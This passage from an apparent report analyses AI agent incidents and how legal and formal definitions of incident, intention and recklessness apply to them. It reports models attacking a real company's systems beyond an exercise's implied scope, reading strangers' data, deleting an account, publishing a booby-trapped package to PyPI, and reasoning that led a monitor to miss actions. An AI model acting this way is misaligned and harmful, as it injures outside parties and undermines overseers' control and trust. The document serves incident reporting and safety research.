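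The bystander test shows what the operator would have said, but not that the agent could have worked it out. A reporter needs evidence from the runs themselves to show that, and some runs contain it. The internal research model declared a real company out of scope although its prompt had never defined a scope. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading malware to the real PyPI was "surely not the intended solution". Both models had derived the limit from the kind of exercise they were in. Opus 4.7 came close to doing the same. When researchers asked where its authorisation came from, it answered that it came from taking part in an exercise with a pre-defined target. That target was itself a limit, and the model had gone beyond it.

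The best defence of Opus 4.7 rests on the false statement in its prompt that it had no internet access. If there is no internet, anything the model can reach must belong to the exercise, and the model did reason that the company was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. This inference was reasonable until the model recognised that the website was real. From then on it had good reason to doubt the prompt's statement, and being able to reach a system no longer showed that the system was in scope. The company might still have agreed to take part. In answer to follow-up questions, the model gave that possibility an average probability of 47%, against 25% for an unrelated company. Companies do pay people to attack them, but professional testers normally get a written list of permitted systems first. In re-runs, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation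 only 1.5% of the time. (Whether it knew that it lacked permission is a separate matter, and the breach doesn't depend on it.)

So an agent can breach an unstated limit, as Opus 4.7 did. But an operator who wrote a careless prompt can call any embarrassing result a breach of an implied limit. A reporter should be able to point to evidence of the limit that existed before the incident, such as the purpose of the exercise or the custom of the trade, and should draw the limit no wider than that evidence supports. Anthropic thinks it plausible, but isn't sure, that publishing a booby-trapped package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise. If it was, the method was within the task, and the breach was using it on a registry that outsiders rely on.

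### Definitions that start from harm

Official definitions of an incident differ in how much they depend on a broken rule. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't is called a hazard. Under this definition, an agent can cause an incident while following all its instructions, and ignoring them is not an incident unless it leads to harm.

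The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern with a higher threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last outcome refers to a rule, and a company would normally be the one that broke it.

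The Act's duties to report such incidents start at different times. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For the most capable general-purpose models, the duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets a deadline of five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, expressly including cyberattacks, and 15 days for serious harm to property. It also calls for an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that led to those outputs. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, by which time a five-day deadline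 would have passed. Its July report mentions notifying Irregular, PyPI and the affected organisations, but no regulator.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four categories of incident depend on severe harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Under the statute, catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The drafters thus used the rules that apply to people without having to say that a model can commit a crime.

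The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. It comes closer than any other category in these laws to treating an incident as a deliberate act, and it is hard to apply without deciding what the model was trying to do. Anthropic later ran one of its internal monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% once the researchers removed that reasoning. Had the monitor been in use at the time, the reasoning would have had the same effect as a successful deception. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading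 anyone. If "deceptive" implies such awareness, self-persuasion falls outside the category, however effective it is.

### The American "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Their central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order tells agencies to use that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", so its use does not indicate how capable an agent is.

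American guidance had previously concentrated on AI as something people attack or use to attack others. CISA's first AI incident exercise, which SecurityWeek covered in 2024, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. As late as May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) listed roles that AI can play in an incident, among them the victim or target of an attack and a deceiver working for an attacker or a defender. According to the National Law Review, the October document treats the AI system as the source of the trouble.

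A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These measures count only if the operator imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The reporter has to use judgment in applying each part of the definition.

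"Significant" describes the actions, not the harm, so an agent can cause a control incident without hurting anyone. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions, either of which might be harmless. The document recommends severity scoring, but operators who score differently will report different numbers of incidents. A bulk download of a stranger's user data should count as significant on any sensible scale, while a single request to a public web page probably shouldn't.

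The Vanguard USA defines an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Whether Opus 4.7's action meets this definition depends on how narrowly one describes it. Anthropic had instructed the model to attack a company's chat application and find a name, but not to attack this particular company's application. The narrower description must be the right one, because otherwise an operator who sets an open-ended goal has "instructed" every means the agent finds, and an agent with such a goal could never cause a control incident.

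On the narrower description, however, nearly everything an agent does is uninstructed. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security firm BeyondTrust, which counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents issued over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The agents chose the steps to produce the results people asked for. The word "uninstructed" therefore excludes little besides direct orders, and the main test is whether the action compromised a policy.

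The phrase "explicit or implicit policies" means that unstated limits count, at least in reports under this guidance. The agencies also list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error among their examples, so a misconfigured test environment doesn't excuse the agent. There was a policy that the exercise should stay offline, and the prompt strongly hinted at it to the model. A sceptic could still argue that Anthropic never "imposed" any isolation, since the connection was open all along, but the lack of a control doesn't mean there was no policy. Under the practices, operators should also define each agent's intended boundary and scope of action beforehand, which would spare the next reporter most of this argument.

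### Injected instructions and planted backdoors

The exclusion of adversaries' instructions has drawn most of the criticism. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent carries them out. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model, usually triggered by a particular cue. Under the agencies' definition, actions produced in either way count as instructed, because the agent did what someone told it to do, even if that person was an intruder.

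This is sensible because the two cases call for different investigations. If an attacker planted the instruction, investigators need to find the attacker and close the way in, which ordinary cybersecurity practice covers. If nobody did, they need to examine the agent, and other copies of the same model may behave the same way. NIST may divide its general guidance similarly. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

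The distinction is less clear than the definition suggests. An agent that obeys a stranger's note has also departed from its mandate, and other users need to know that the agent will do this. Instructions can also come from sources that are hard to call adversarial. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, the model could find a message board where other AI agents had left notes on how to carry out an attack. None of the production models attacked, but if one had followed those notes, a reporter would have had to decide whether another agent in the same position is an "adversarial source".

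A more practical objection, from the BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarised, is that responders can seldom apply the distinction when it matters, because at the start they usually don't know why the agent acted. They have the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security and paid for the article, but NIST's workshop also supports the objection. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the usual monitoring of networks and user accounts may not capture prompt injection at all, and an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce the event.

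Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time anyone asks whether an injection was responsible. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, notes that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini.

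This is an argument for making the classification provisional. A first report can record that the agent took an action its operator had not ordered and that nobody has yet ruled out an injection. Investigators can decide whether it was a control incident only after someone has read everything the agent read. Preserving full logs, including actions that the controls rejected, as the agencies advise, would make that possible.

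TechRadar also criticises the document's treatment of victims. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and says about half involved actions that reached an outside party. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of those outside parties was doing either at the time. The criticism is partly unfair, because the practices tell operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target. But the definition of a control incident counts only breaches of the operator's policies. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had its own rules about who could delete its users, and those rules have no bearing on whether a control incident took place. For the company this was an intrusion, and TechRadar sensibly advises victims to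 report such events as intrusions.

### How databases record intent

Public databases sort incidents after the fact, mostly from news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer collection, accepts any "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The word is well chosen, since its editors can rarely check. The best-known scheme for coding causes comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024 to organise the risks described in the research literature. It has three causal fields:

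- entity: whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the harm;
- intent: whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or unspecified;
- timing: whether it came before or after deployment.

A related MIT project uses a language model to apply the same fields to entries in the AI Incident Database.

In this scheme, an outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. This definition doesn't distinguish intending an outcome from foreseeing it. Other schemes use the word differently. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divide AI incidents into "intentional" ones, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and "unintentional" ones, which include unauthorised decisions by the system. Because "intentional" there refers to an attacker's intent, a break-in that an agent knowingly carried out would be classed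 as unintentional.

Even if coders agree on what "intentional" means, those working from press reports mostly learn what the developer has decided to publish. Someone coding the Opus 4.7 runs on 31 July would have read that the model recognised the company's system as real and carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. They would naturally have chosen "unintentional", since Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure. By 10 September the same coder would have read that attacking a system the model believed was real had been reckless, and might have changed the code, although they already knew in July that the model had recognised the system as real. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but not the Opus 4.7 one, so outsiders can't check either account of the Opus 4.7 runs. Coders would do better to enter "unspecified" and note whose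 account they relied on. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that uneven data from separate reporting schemes may be useless for statistics. It cites voluntary reporting in American healthcare, which missed incidents and produced figures that couldn't be compared. The intent field seems especially vulnerable to this problem, since the count of "intentional" AI incidents could rise simply because developers had begun publishing more of their models' reasoning.

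### The Opus 4.7 runs under each definition

The table classifies the four runs together, counting both the bulk access to users' data and the deleted account.

| Definition | Does it apply? | What decides the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, AI incident | Probably | Loss of an account and of privacy, whoever was at fault |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Unclear | Whether EU data-protection duties covered these users; no death or major damage |
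| EU code of practice | Probably, if EU law applies | Whether this was a "serious" cybersecurity breach |
| California SB 53 | No | No injury or catastrophic harm, and no deception of the developer |
| US control incident | Yes | An uninstructed attack on an outsider, against an implicit policy |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | A credible allegation of harm is enough |
| MIT causal fields | AI; intentional for the data access, unspecified for the deletion; pre-deployment | What the model expected, on Anthropic's account |

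The tests were of a kind that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so the natural MIT timing code is "pre-deployment". That code looks odd beside the harm, because strangers lost data.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each definition counts, as changing one fact at a time shows. Suppose an attacker had planted a note in the exercise directing the model to the real company. The company's users would have suffered the same loss and the OECD classification would not change, but the case would no longer be a control incident, and a coder might well change the MIT entity from AI to human. Now suppose the company's server had been down from the start, instead of failing late in the attack as it did. No data would have been lost, so the OECD would call the event a hazard, while under the US definition the attempt would be at least a near miss. No version would qualify as an incident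 under California's SB 53, which covers either far greater harm or a kind of deception for which there is no evidence here.

The label therefore tells a reader little unless the report also names the norm. Eurasia Review proposes that every report record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. For the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the entry for the boundary might be: *Implied limit of the exercise: attack no outside party. Not stated in the prompt, which wrongly said there was no internet access. Crossed between actions 1,816 and 1,838, when the model found a real company's site and attacked it. The company had given no permission.*

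## Defining intention, knowledge and recklessness for machines

The boundary entry for the Opus 4.7 run leaves out what the model meant to do and what it knew. A report can add these only if it uses definitions that a second reader could check against the same transcript. Criminal law has long had such definitions, and over the past decade or so computer scientists have turned some of them into formulas.

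### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and many US states have adapted it. Under the Code, a person who causes a harmful result can be at fault in four ways:

- purpose: causing the result was the person's "conscious object";
- knowledge: the person was aware that the result was practically certain;
- recklessness: the person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved;
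- negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a conscious state, so a writer who alleges one of them needs evidence of what the agent was aware of. Negligence requires only that the agent fell short of a standard of care. Recklessness also involves a standard, because somebody has to decide whether the risk was justifiable. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that no single probability can serve as the threshold, because a risk that is acceptable when the worst outcome is a broken window may be indefensible when somebody could die. He also asks whether the standard for a machine should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. People have little basis for judging what a model ought to notice, although they are good at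 judging this about other people.

Grades of fault such as intention, knowledge and recklessness apply to each element of an offence separately. In a case of unauthorised access, the elements might be that the agent got in, that the system belonged to an outsider, and that the outsider had not agreed. Opus 4.7 got in on purpose and recognised the company as real, but apparently assumed that it had permission. "The model acted knowingly" would be true of the first two elements but doubtful for the third, so a report should grade each one separately.

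The Code also treats awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact is false. A sincere belief that the internet was a simulation would therefore rule out knowledge, however poor the grounds for it. If the model had no doubt, the belief would also rule out recklessness and leave only negligence.

### What Anthropic means by recklessness

In September, Anthropic defined recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The legal definition depends on what someone was aware of on a particular occasion, whereas Anthropic's describes a tendency and doesn't require awareness of the risk. A model that was unaware it could hurt anyone might therefore be reckless under Anthropic's definition, but in law it would be negligent at most.

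Anthropic called Opus 4.7's attack reckless because the model believed the target was real. But recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, and the model almost never questioned whether it had permission. Unless other evidence shows that the model was aware of the risk, "negligent" is the closer legal term.

Anthropic called Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings negligent because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. This use of "negligent" is close to the legal meaning. Elsewhere, Anthropic wrote that the model's early answers suggested it "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". A lawyer would call that recklessness, since knowledge requires near-certainty of harm. Engineers can reasonably use "reckless" for a behaviour they want to train out of a model, but a report for outsiders should define the word or use something plainer, such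 as "kept going despite the risk".

A company can be reckless too. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge, treats a company as reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable. Recklessness of this kind is easier to check than a model's awareness, because the evidence should be in the company's own files.

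### Blame as a difference in probability

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with a causal model, which is a set of variables, including the agent's action, with equations for how each variable depends on the others. The agent may be unsure which equations hold or what the background facts are, so the paper adds a probability for each possibility. It also adds a utility function, which gives a number to every complete way things could turn out.

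Suppose an agent is looking for a flag in an exercise and finds a system it could enter. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the system belongs to the exercise and holds the flag, and a 40% chance that it belongs to a stranger and doesn't. Entering a stranger's system harms the owner. The agent can stop, enter, or ask its operator, who always answers correctly and lets it in if the system is part of the exercise. The agent gains 10 points for the flag and loses 1 for harming a stranger. It also loses 1 point for the effort of entering, or 2 points in total for the effort and delay of asking and any entry that follows.

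| Action | Chance of flag | Chance of harm | Effort and delay | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Enter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 4.6 |

The agent enters, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 − 1 = 4.6 is the highest figure. To find how blameworthy it is for the harm, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first calculate how much more likely the action *a* made the bad outcome φ than an alternative *a′* would have:

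δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

Entering made harm 0.4 more likely than either alternative. They then reduce the figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more, since we don't usually blame someone for refusing to give up his life to save another person:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action, such as effort or danger. Whoever makes the judgement chooses *N*, which must be larger than any of these costs. The larger *N* is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent for not choosing it. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of *db* across the alternatives. With *N* = 10, *db* is 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36 relative to asking and 0.4 relative to stopping, which would have cost less than entering, so the degree of blameworthiness is 0.4. A smaller *N* would make the failure to ask more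 excusable but wouldn't change this result, because the agent could always have stopped.

The 0.4 came from the agent's own estimate, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think we should always use that. They would use the probabilities the person should have had when, for example, a driver who has had several beers sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, or a doctor believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. If biased reasoning had led the agent to estimate a 5% chance that the system was a stranger's, its blameworthiness would be 0.05 by its own estimate and 0.4 on the evidence. A report on biased reasoning should give both numbers, or at least describe both estimates, because the difference between them measures the bias.

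The method works less well for groups. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each gets little blame for the collapse of the stock, because his own restraint would probably not have saved it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for several interacting agents. It proves that checking them is in the complexity class PSPACE, and so is no harder than checking a similar existing logic. That is encouraging for designers who can write down every agent's options and strategy, but someone with only a transcript would have to guess most of them.

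### Intention as the reason for a choice

Blameworthiness in this sense takes no account of what the agent was trying to do. For that, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what would have happened to the agent's preferences if it could have had some outcome anyway. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a)

where EU is expected utility and the maximum is over a "reference set" of alternatives. *O* must also contain nothing superfluous: if a smaller set passes the test, the larger one doesn't count. Finally, the agent intends a particular result, such as finding the flag, if it thought that result possible and no other result it thought possible would have been better in expectation.

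The next table gives the expected utility of each action when one outcome is fixed as it would be if the agent entered.

| What is fixed | Stop | Ask | Enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 4.6 |
| The flag | 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| The harm | −0.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Effort and delay | −1 | 5 | 4.6 |

If the agent would get the flag either way, stopping becomes better than entering, so the agent intended to get the flag. If the harm would happen either way, entering is still the best choice, so the agent did not intend the harm. If the agent instead *gained* 5 points from hurting a stranger, entering would be worth 7 points, and stopping would be at least as good (8 points) only if both the flag and the harm would happen either way. The agent would then have intended both.

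In the last row, the agent also intended to avoid the delay, because it would have asked if asking had taken no more effort than entering. This intention appears only if the reference set includes asking. If asking is the *only* alternative, getting the flag no longer counts as intended, because asking would have found it just as often. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the comparison, and suggest that the reference set might include both doing nothing and whatever society regards as the moral choice. A report can name the alternative in each case by saying that the agent entered rather than stopping in order to get the flag, and entered rather than asking in order to save time. The second statement is probably more useful to whoever has to prevent a repeat.

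*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this test. Under its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. Under this definition, the flag in the numerical example is also intended and the harm is unintended.

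Ward and colleagues changed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's last step because it can treat an agent as intending an outcome it has no influence over. For example, a recommendation algorithm might perform best when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it doesn't cause anyone to fall asleep. They therefore consider intention separately in each possible situation, and count an outcome as intended only where the agent's choice affected it.

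However, the definition gives an odd result if the system in the example turns out to be the stranger's. The flag wasn't there, so getting in was no use to the agent, and access *in that situation* was no part of its reason for acting. Under the definition, it therefore did not intentionally gain access to the stranger's system. Few people would accept that argument from a burglar who broke into the wrong house. It is better to record what the agent intended before it found out whose system it was, which was to get into that system regardless of who owned it.

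Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that doesn't use utilities. If an investigator guarantees an outcome and the agent then changes its behaviour, the outcome counts as intended. They prove that this agrees with the first version for an agent that always responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only for a strictly better result. They tested it on GPT-4 by telling the model to make a user say "banana". The model stopped trying to elicit the word when the user said it unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple" instead.

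In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. This addition secured the outcome being tested, that the user would know how to make C-4, but it also gave the model new information. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. The refusal may therefore not show that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as a naive reading of the test would imply.

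An investigator of the flag agent would face the same problem. Giving it the flag to see whether it stops is a fair test. But telling it that a stranger's data has already leaked, to see whether it continues, would also reveal that a stranger is involved. When Anthropic resampled the Opus 4.7 run with a no-access banner, it changed what the model had reason to believe, which is a good way to test belief but not intention in this sense.

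### Means and side effects

Anyone who intends an end also intends the steps they take to reach it. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate aim was to expose corruption. The formal tests also treat means as intended. Under them, the flag agent intended to gain access to the system, because if someone had guaranteed it access, stopping would have been worth 5.6 points, more than entering.

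Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how finely the writer divides up events. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a looping side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the causal model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the hit but not the death, but if one variable covers both, they intended the death too.

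Opus 4.7 read users' data to look for the flag, so reading the data was a means. The same trick would add a separate variable for the users' loss of privacy and call that loss a side effect. A report shouldn't do this, even though the formula allows it, because strangers lose their privacy when someone reads their data.

Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance doesn't want the passengers to die, and under both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ward's, he doesn't intend their deaths. English courts can still convict him of murder, because he knows that their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and its nearest equivalent in the Model Penal Code is knowledge. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together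 with the result the agent is aiming at.

The second condition covers bombs that might not work. If a bomb has only a 10% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the plan succeeds, and Ashton rightly counts them as obliquely intended. The flag agent did not obliquely intend harm, because harm was 40% likely when it entered and impossible if it found the flag. But it was reckless, because it was aware of the 40% risk and could have removed it for one extra point of effort. If the only way to reach the flag had been to lock out the system's owner, the agent would have obliquely intended that harm, however unlikely the break-in was to succeed.

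Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is harder to defend. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, and could foresee causing it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, but Ashton allows an "implicit aim" wherever an alternative was foreseeably less likely to cause it. The bomber could have left the bomb at home, so on this definition he directly intended the deaths, which makes a separate category of oblique intent unnecessary. The flag agent could have stopped, so it directly intended the harm too. Ashton includes the clause because courts can't observe what the accused was thinking and have to infer aims from choices. Courts do have to do this, but the existence of a safer option is weak evidence of an aim, since nearly every careless act also had a safer alternative.

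### Where a language model's utilities come from

The example specified the flag agent's utilities. Nobody writes down a utility function for a language model, so an investigator has to obtain one another way.

One source is the model's own answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computed utilities from language models' stated preferences and reported coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in the training data. This does not establish that the same values govern what a model does 1,400 actions into a hacking exercise.

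Another source of evidence is the model's behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a text maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations, and its values by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would make the observed choices most probable. In a held-out test, the fitted values predicted only 45% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Even given what it seemed to believe, the model often didn't make the best move by its own fitted values, though reasoning before acting roughly halved the shortfall. In three cases it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway.

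The formal definitions assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and the small model in the toy maze often didn't. Some of the poor fit may come from the method, and the results may not carry over to Mythos 5.

*Operational Agency* (2026) looks at the system's design instead. It argues that a reward function built to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe, while a broad goal like maximising engagement regardless of the consequences might point to recklessness or negligence. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly applies Ward's definition to design, counting an outcome as intended if it is the reason for the system's architecture. This approach makes sense where designers chose the harmful goal, but nobody designed Claude to attack strangers.

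An agent's instructions are usually the best first evidence of what it valued. They show that the agent was trying to get the flag, but not how much it cared about harming strangers. The findings don't always depend on the exact figure. In the numerical example, the agent would enter if it counted the harm as a loss of less than 2.5 points, and every value from zero up to that gives the same answers about what it intended. An investigator can vary the uncertain number in this way and report only the findings that stay the same.

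A more basic doubt is whether the system has a goal at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that pursuing the goal predicts its behaviour, as wanting cheese predicts the movements of a mouse in a maze. It objects that this leaves open what counts as *wanting* cheese. Different goals can also predict the same behaviour. "Find the flag" and "do what the operator asked" fit most of a hacking transcript equally well, and predict different actions only when the operator says to stop.

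### One run or many

A model that enters the system in 70 of 100 re-runs and asks in the other 30 doesn't obviously have one intention. Ward and colleagues allow for random behaviour by giving the agent a private random number as one of the background facts. But an agent that maximises utility has no reason to choose at random unless it values the options equally. A model is very unlikely to value breaking in and asking exactly equally.

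In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation. They sampled several models at least 30 times per question and split the errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong in different ways. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. When asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal, which favours treating harm as a statistical event.

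That may be right about failures in general, but an agent's results can vary while its aim stays constant, because it can try different routes to the same flag. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same real company, which looks more like bias than variance, though it also matters how many other runs didn't attack it.

For a report, it is simplest to ascribe intention to a run and propensity to the model. Ashton insists that intention must exist at the moment of acting, so the investigator has to identify that moment in the run. Okcu and colleagues found that the maze agent's preferred move changed six times on average while it reasoned, and typically settled about halfway through. The investigator should therefore branch from the transcript after the reasoning has finished, just before the tool call, and compare how often the agent makes the call when the outcome is already secured and when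 it is not. If the rate falls from 70% to 5% when the agent already has the flag, that is strong evidence that it was acting to get the flag. A fall to 60% would be very little evidence of this.

### Whether a thermostat has intentions

Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test covers "a very broad range of systems". By this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns on the heating but would leave it off if something else were guaranteed to warm the room. Legal definitions have a similar problem. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that even a simple program trained by reward and unable to plan might meet this definition,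 though it concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says there is still no consensus on how to formalise intention, and notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". The thesis develops its own definition of intention for agents with perfect information.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring intention by degrees. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then average the scores to assign one of five levels of "functional intentionality". They say that nobody has validated the scale. Averaging is also a problem, because a system that scored zero on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, although it could not anticipate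 any of the harm it caused. The score also describes a system's general characteristics, so it can help decide how closely to supervise an agent but can't establish what the agent intended in a particular incident.

Ward's test can attribute intention to a thermostat, but this is less of a problem than it seems. Under the test, saying that an agent intended an outcome means saying what would have made it stop. That can be true of a thermostat without anyone blaming it, and it is useful to know about an agent that has broken into a stranger's system. Knowledge and recklessness are more demanding. Knowledge requires the agent to have represented the harm as certain, and recklessness requires it to have represented the harm as a risk. A thermostat has no representation of the neighbour whose pipes it might burst. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack,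 so an investigator has at least one statement in its transcript to test.

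## Testing what the agent knew and aimed at

Early in a session of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 reasoned that a real upload would be a real attack. It published the package about 1,300 actions later, and an investigator has to find out whether it still had any doubt by then. In September Anthropic tried reading the chain of thought, interrupting the model with questions, re-running it from edited transcripts, and examining its internal activity. Most of this work concerned Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. Anthropic took only a preliminary look at the early Opus 4.6 because it found that run so late.

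The UK AI Security Institute ran similar experiments on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Their report is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's findings, although it concerns a different transcript and the two teams discussed their results as they went. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four Claude incidents yet. METR staff did publish a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied only on the text of that August risk report.

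### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought's advantage over every other source is that the model wrote it at the time. In Mythos 5's chain of thought, Anthropic found only three places, about 1% of the total, where the model clearly took what it was seeing as a sign of the real internet. The model described the material as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

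Researchers tested whether the evidence was that unclear by showing the same tool outputs to fresh instances of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so.

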